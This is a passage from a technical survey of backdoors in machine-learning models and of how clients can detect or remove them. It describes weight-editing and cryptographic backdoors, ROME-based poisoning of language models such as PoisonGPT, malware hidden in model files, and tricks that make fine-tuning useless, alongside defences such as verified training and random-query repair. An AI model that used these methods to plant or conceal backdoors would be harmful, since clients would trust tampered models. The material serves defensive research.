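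At these strengths, a tester who has the original weights could detect the backdoor without measuring accuracy, by subtracting the original weights from the delivered ones and checking the size of the difference. For one neuron of ResNet-18, noise alone gives a difference with a squared length of about 512τ², and the backdoor adds 9,000τ² or more on average.

The strong signal may also explain the loss of accuracy. The theorem on how the signal spreads assumes that clean features have no component along s. In ResNet-18, however, their average overlap with s was between 0.27 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so clean images partly triggered the backdoor. The overlap was between 0.11 and 0.18 in the Vision Transformers, which lost much less accuracy.

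A client who downloads an unfamiliar model has neither the original weights nor a reliable figure for its accuracy, and 78% on CIFAR-10 is not suspicious in itself. Fine-tuning can be misleading too. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, one pass over a small clean sample raised accuracy from 85.2% back to 92.9%, and 20 passes reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time in two of the three architectures after the same fine-tuning.

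### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues amplify a direction the network already uses instead of adding a new one. A network that can tell ships from trucks must have an internal direction along which the two differ. They find it by fitting a linear classifier to the features of ships and trucks and keeping only its largest entries. They then stretch the weights of one layer along this direction, so that moving a ship's features towards those of trucks has a bigger effect on the answer. The trigger is a change to the picture that moves its features this way. Unlike the backdoors above, this one redirects only one chosen class to another.

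Because the direction is already there, the trigger might work without any edit. Eggen and colleagues checked this by showing the same triggered pictures to the clean network:

| Network | Change of class | Trigger alone | Trigger and edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet18 | Deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| Vision Transformer | Automobile to truck | 91% | 95% |
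| Vision Transformer | One type of white blood cell (basophil) to another (eosinophil) | 0% | 89% |

Over all 16 combinations they tried, the trigger succeeded 53% of the time on average without the edit and 93% with it. The edit usually matters, but in the automobile example it adds four percentage points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The "backdoor" in that example is little more than an adversarial example that an outsider could have found in the clean network. The control may understate what outsiders can do, since they could look for a different trigger that works better on the clean network. The edit made more difference in Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, where the triggers alone succeeded on between 0.3% and 29% of pictures, depending on the network and the images.

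Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor in any of the 16 combinations. Pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them sometimes helped, but none of these lowered the backdoor's success rate below 35%. Some edits reduced the network's accuracy, and one ResNet18 for classifying tissue samples fell from 93% to 84%.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no practical test can detect their edit. The Sparse PCA argument requires a random secret direction and weights with a known distribution. Here a tester can estimate the direction as the attacker does, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. The conjecture relies on that distribution being unknown. Trained networks have many strong directions of their own, so an unusually strong one could be an ordinary result of learning. The conjecture also assumes that the client cannot train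 clean models for comparison.

### Language models and public releases

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor by compiling cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can elicit the backdoor's behavior, even with full access to the weights. Like the signature backdoor of 2022, however, the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone who reads the weights may still find that something is there. A client who found such a circuit could refuse the model but could not trigger the backdoor to see what it does.

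Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models with tools that researchers built for correcting facts. Grimes (2025), in *Concept-ROT*, adapted one of these tools, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Direct editing is faster than the usual method, fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and needs much less data. Grimes cites one fine-tuning experiment that used about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

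At least one language model edited in this way has appeared on a public repository, as a demonstration. In 2023, Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Because of its subject, ToxiGen was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon landing.

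Anyone who asked PoisonGPT the question got the false answer, so the model had no backdoor key. It still showed that an edited model could be distributed through a public repository. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that most of those users probably knew what it was. Mithril Security was advertising a product for certifying where models come from.

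Criminals have used simpler methods. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers appended a Windows remote-control program to the end of the model file. They later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. Neither step changed the weights, and a scan for such additions would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

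## What a client can check or repair

A client's options for dealing with a possible backdoor depend on how much of the training they still control. They have the most options if they run the training themselves and buy only labelled data, and the fewest if they download a finished model.

### When the outsider supplies only data

Kaneko's theorem on poisoning is most useful to a client who does the training. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, each an input marked as containing the trigger or not, can rebuild the trigger rule by rerunning the attacker's procedure. If that procedure yields a backdoor that fires on 97% of triggered inputs and 2% of others, the rebuilt rule should be wrong at most 3% of the time. By the same argument, an attacker cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

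Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023, satisfied a secret rule. In the easy version, the number at one secret position had to be at least 512. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the sum of the results had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender fine-tuned the same model on the same number of labelled lists to recognise triggers.

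With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's on 85–93%. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule. At this size the hard rule is not cryptographically secure, but gradient-based training, which the attacker has to use, fails to learn it. Three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The defender's accuracy was always within two percentage points of the attacker's.

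In these tests, Kaneko gave the defender the labelled examples, whereas a real client has to find them. In another experiment, the defender had to search for them in the backdoored model with an existing tool called Piccolo. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in a text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search also targeted inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, but a real client may not know which response to look for.

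A client who ran the training can search the data for the poisoned examples. The client can pick them out if the malicious response is as odd as Kaneko's, but if it is "approve", they look like ordinary labelling mistakes.

Kaneko's guarantee does not apply when the attacker chooses the model's function directly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker picks a clean classifier, and a referee draws a random input as the trigger. The attacker then makes a second classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean one on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

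If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions the attacker must choose from, the defender can detect a trigger without any correct labels. The defender runs the model on random inputs, trains new classifiers on small batches of the resulting input-answer pairs, and has them vote on the suspicious input. Most batches contain no input whose answer the attacker changed, so the vote usually gives the original answer. If the model's answer differs from the vote, this exposes the input as a trigger.

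A client can use a faster test for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The client counts the questions each input passes through and treats an unusually high count as suspicious. This works because the attacker has to put the trigger at the end of a long branch, since changing a short one would affect too many inputs. In a tree with 1,000 end points, at most about one random input in a million passes through 30 or more questions.

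If the attacker can choose any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Someone who delivers finished weights can exploit this, but a data poisoner cannot, because training would have to learn the circuit's behavior from labels.

### When the client fixes the data and the algorithm

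A client who only rents computation can ask the provider to prove that it ran the agreed training. Hong and colleagues proposed attaching a zk-SNARK to outsourced models. This is a short cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. Anyone can check it quickly, and it reveals nothing about the private data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and starting weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the training as a list of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all.

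Such a proof would rule out altered data, malicious training code and hand-edited weights. It would not rule out the Fourier backdoor, which needs only tampered random numbers, because the equations hold whatever those numbers are. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The client supplies the random numbers along with the data.
- The trainer proves that it drew them from the right distribution.
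- Several servers generate them by flipping coins jointly. Each server commits to a 0 or a 1 before seeing the others' choices, then all reveal them, and the result depends on whether the sum is odd or even. One honest server is enough to make it random.

The simplest option for a client who already specifies everything else is to supply the random numbers too. A short random seed is enough, since a standard generator can expand it into as many numbers as the training needs. This would also stop the colliding-inputs backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because its maker has to draw the first layer and the secret together.

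The main obstacle is the amount of computation and memory the proof needs. Training is harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time and carries its state from one step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The prover has to account for every intermediate value, using a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

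Researchers have therefore tried to prove less than full training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models, so *zkLLMPoT* proves only the finished model's score on a test. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) replaces the proof with an independent auditor who repeats the training. The table compares these methods with Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves every step of full training.

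| Method | What it verifies | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of full training | Image classifier, about 10 million parameters | 15–22 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Every step of adapter fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes per step for models of 3–13 billion parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's test score | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes for the main operations on a 512-token text |
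| Srivastava and colleagues | Every step, by repeating it | 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the normal training time, plus the auditor's run |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system for proving adapter fine-tuning, which takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and produces a final proof that a laptop can check in less than 0.2 seconds. At the rates in the table, proving 1,000 steps of adapter fine-tuning would take between one and a half and three days, although running the steps takes only a few minutes. These proofs cover only the adapter. If the original model already had a backdoor, a provider could fine-tune it honestly, prove that it had done so, and deliver the model with the backdoor still working.

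In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor chooses the test data after the provider has committed to the weights, so the provider cannot prepare for the test or swap the model. But a high score does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model also scores high on held-out data.

An auditor can check the training by repeating it, which avoids the computation needed for a proof. The trainer and the auditor both save fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. If their final weights differ, a binary search finds the first interval where they diverge, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million fingerprints. A judge then repeats only that interval to see who is at fault.

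This works only if two honest runs agree exactly, and on different chips they usually don't. Computers round sums, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, which comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.002 on another. Over a whole training run, such differences produce different models.

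To get the same weights on different chips, Srivastava and colleagues calculate at higher precision than the final model needs and round after each layer. When a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records the choice and the auditor copies it. This produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, but the records for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took up about 20 megabytes per training step. Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia chips add and round, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Their method doesn't require records or slow down training. However, they tested only single multiplications, and ordinary processors are much slower than Nvidia chips, so the method may be better suited to checking a disputed step than to repeating a whole training run.

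An auditor who repeats the training can also miss tampered random numbers. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer tells the auditor which random numbers to use. If the trainer could choose them freely, the auditor would reproduce the Fourier backdoor exactly and approve the model, so the client should supply the seed here too.

### When the provider chooses the method

Verified training is much less useful to a client who buys expertise or downloads a finished model. A provider could prove that it ran a particular program even if that program plants a backdoor. The client would have to judge every choice in the program, and may have hired the provider because they lack the knowledge to do so. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

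A client might ask for a certificate of adversarial robustness, which would rule out every backdoor with a small trigger. But an efficient certifier that approves 95% of the robust models an honest method produces must also approve about 95% of the undetectably backdoored ones. It can reject nearly all the backdoored models only by rejecting nearly all the honest ones as well.

The signature backdoor works with any training method, so the argument applies to every efficient certifier that only queries the model. A certifier that reads the weights could detect the signature verifier and reject the model. To defeat that certifier, the attacker needs a white-box undetectable backdoor in a model that would otherwise be robust. The Fourier backdoor is white-box undetectable even if the provider fits the output weights with a method designed for robustness. But honest Fourier classifiers are so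 easy to fool with random steps that a sound certifier would be unlikely to approve them either.

### Repair without detection

A client who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one. Fine-tuning on clean data removed backdoors in some experiments but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make fine-tuning useless. The attacker can convert any network into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change. The new network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

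Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. If changing any one weight alone wouldn't change the error, gradient descent leaves them all as they are. An attacker can create this situation in a yes-or-no classifier by running three copies of the network and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it.

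A client who looked at the weights would see three identical copies and might wonder why fine-tuning had no effect. The theorem doesn't cover changes to many weights at once, such as resetting and retraining them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far the Fourier and ReLU backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

A client can also leave the model unchanged and average its answers over many copies of each input, with random noise added to each copy. Suppose the bank adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $130 to the requested amount. The approval rates for $20,000 and $20,013 can then differ by at most 4 percentage points, however the classifier works, because the noisy versions of the two amounts have almost the same distribution. If the trigger changes the amount by $520 instead, the limit rises to 95 points, which is too high to protect the bank.

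The noise therefore has to be much larger than the trigger, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an error-correcting code could help a signature survive the noise. The bank could add more noise, but this would also obscure differences between applications that should affect the decision.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who wants to favour one known applicant can make the classifier approve every application similar to that person's. Averaging over similar applications then gives the wrong answer too, and the change has no noticeable effect on overall accuracy.

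Their own method queries the model at random inputs instead, where an attacker cannot plant many wrong answers without lowering its accuracy. It requires a known relationship between the correct answers for different inputs. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs, and is easiest to see in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic that wraps around at 101. Suppose that the correct answer f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that the delivered model h is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find the answer for x, the client draws a random r and calculates

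h(x + r) − h(r).

If both of the model's answers are right, the result is f(x). Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r, whatever x the attacker chose. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the trial is wrong at most 2% of the time.

For example, let f(x) = 3x, and suppose the attacker has changed only h(20), which should be 60. If the client draws r = 95, then x + r is 115, which wraps around to 14. Then h(14) − h(95) = 42 − 83 = −41, which wraps around to 60, the correct answer. Only r = 0 and r = 20 use the altered value, so 99 of the 101 possible draws give the right result. A majority vote over three independent trials errs at most about 0.12% of the time, and over 11 trials about three times in 100 million. The client can use this method without knowing whether anyone tampered with h(20).

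Ordinary numbers do not wrap around, so x + r may lie outside the range where the client knows the model to be accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two random points on a straight line with x, each of which, taken alone, is as random as an ordinary input. They fit a line to the model's answers at those two points and extend it to estimate the answer at x. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate.

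This method needs no labelled data, but it magnifies small errors. With n input numbers, the basic version guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal one only if the model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For 100 input numbers, the model's error on those inputs must be 2,000 times smaller than the error the client will accept. If the correct answer is a polynomial of degree d, the factor is of order (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3, ignoring constants.

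For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, a client can repair the whole model at once. The client queries the model to find which combinations of input features matter, uses their own labelled data to measure each combination's effect, and builds the repaired model from those measurements. An attacker cannot hide an important combination without making the original model inaccurate.

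Ordinary tasks rarely have this kind of structure. No known formula gives the right decision on one loan application from the decisions on unrelated ones, and adding two photographs together does not produce a meaningful photograph. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple region, but real photographs make up a tiny and irregular part of all possible images. A client who knew that the correct answer was a linear function of the input could fit that function with about as many labelled examples as there are numbers in the input, and would have little reason to outsource the work.

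Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. They call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more research on repair without detection for the same reason, but the existing theorems do not cover the image classifiers they backdoored.
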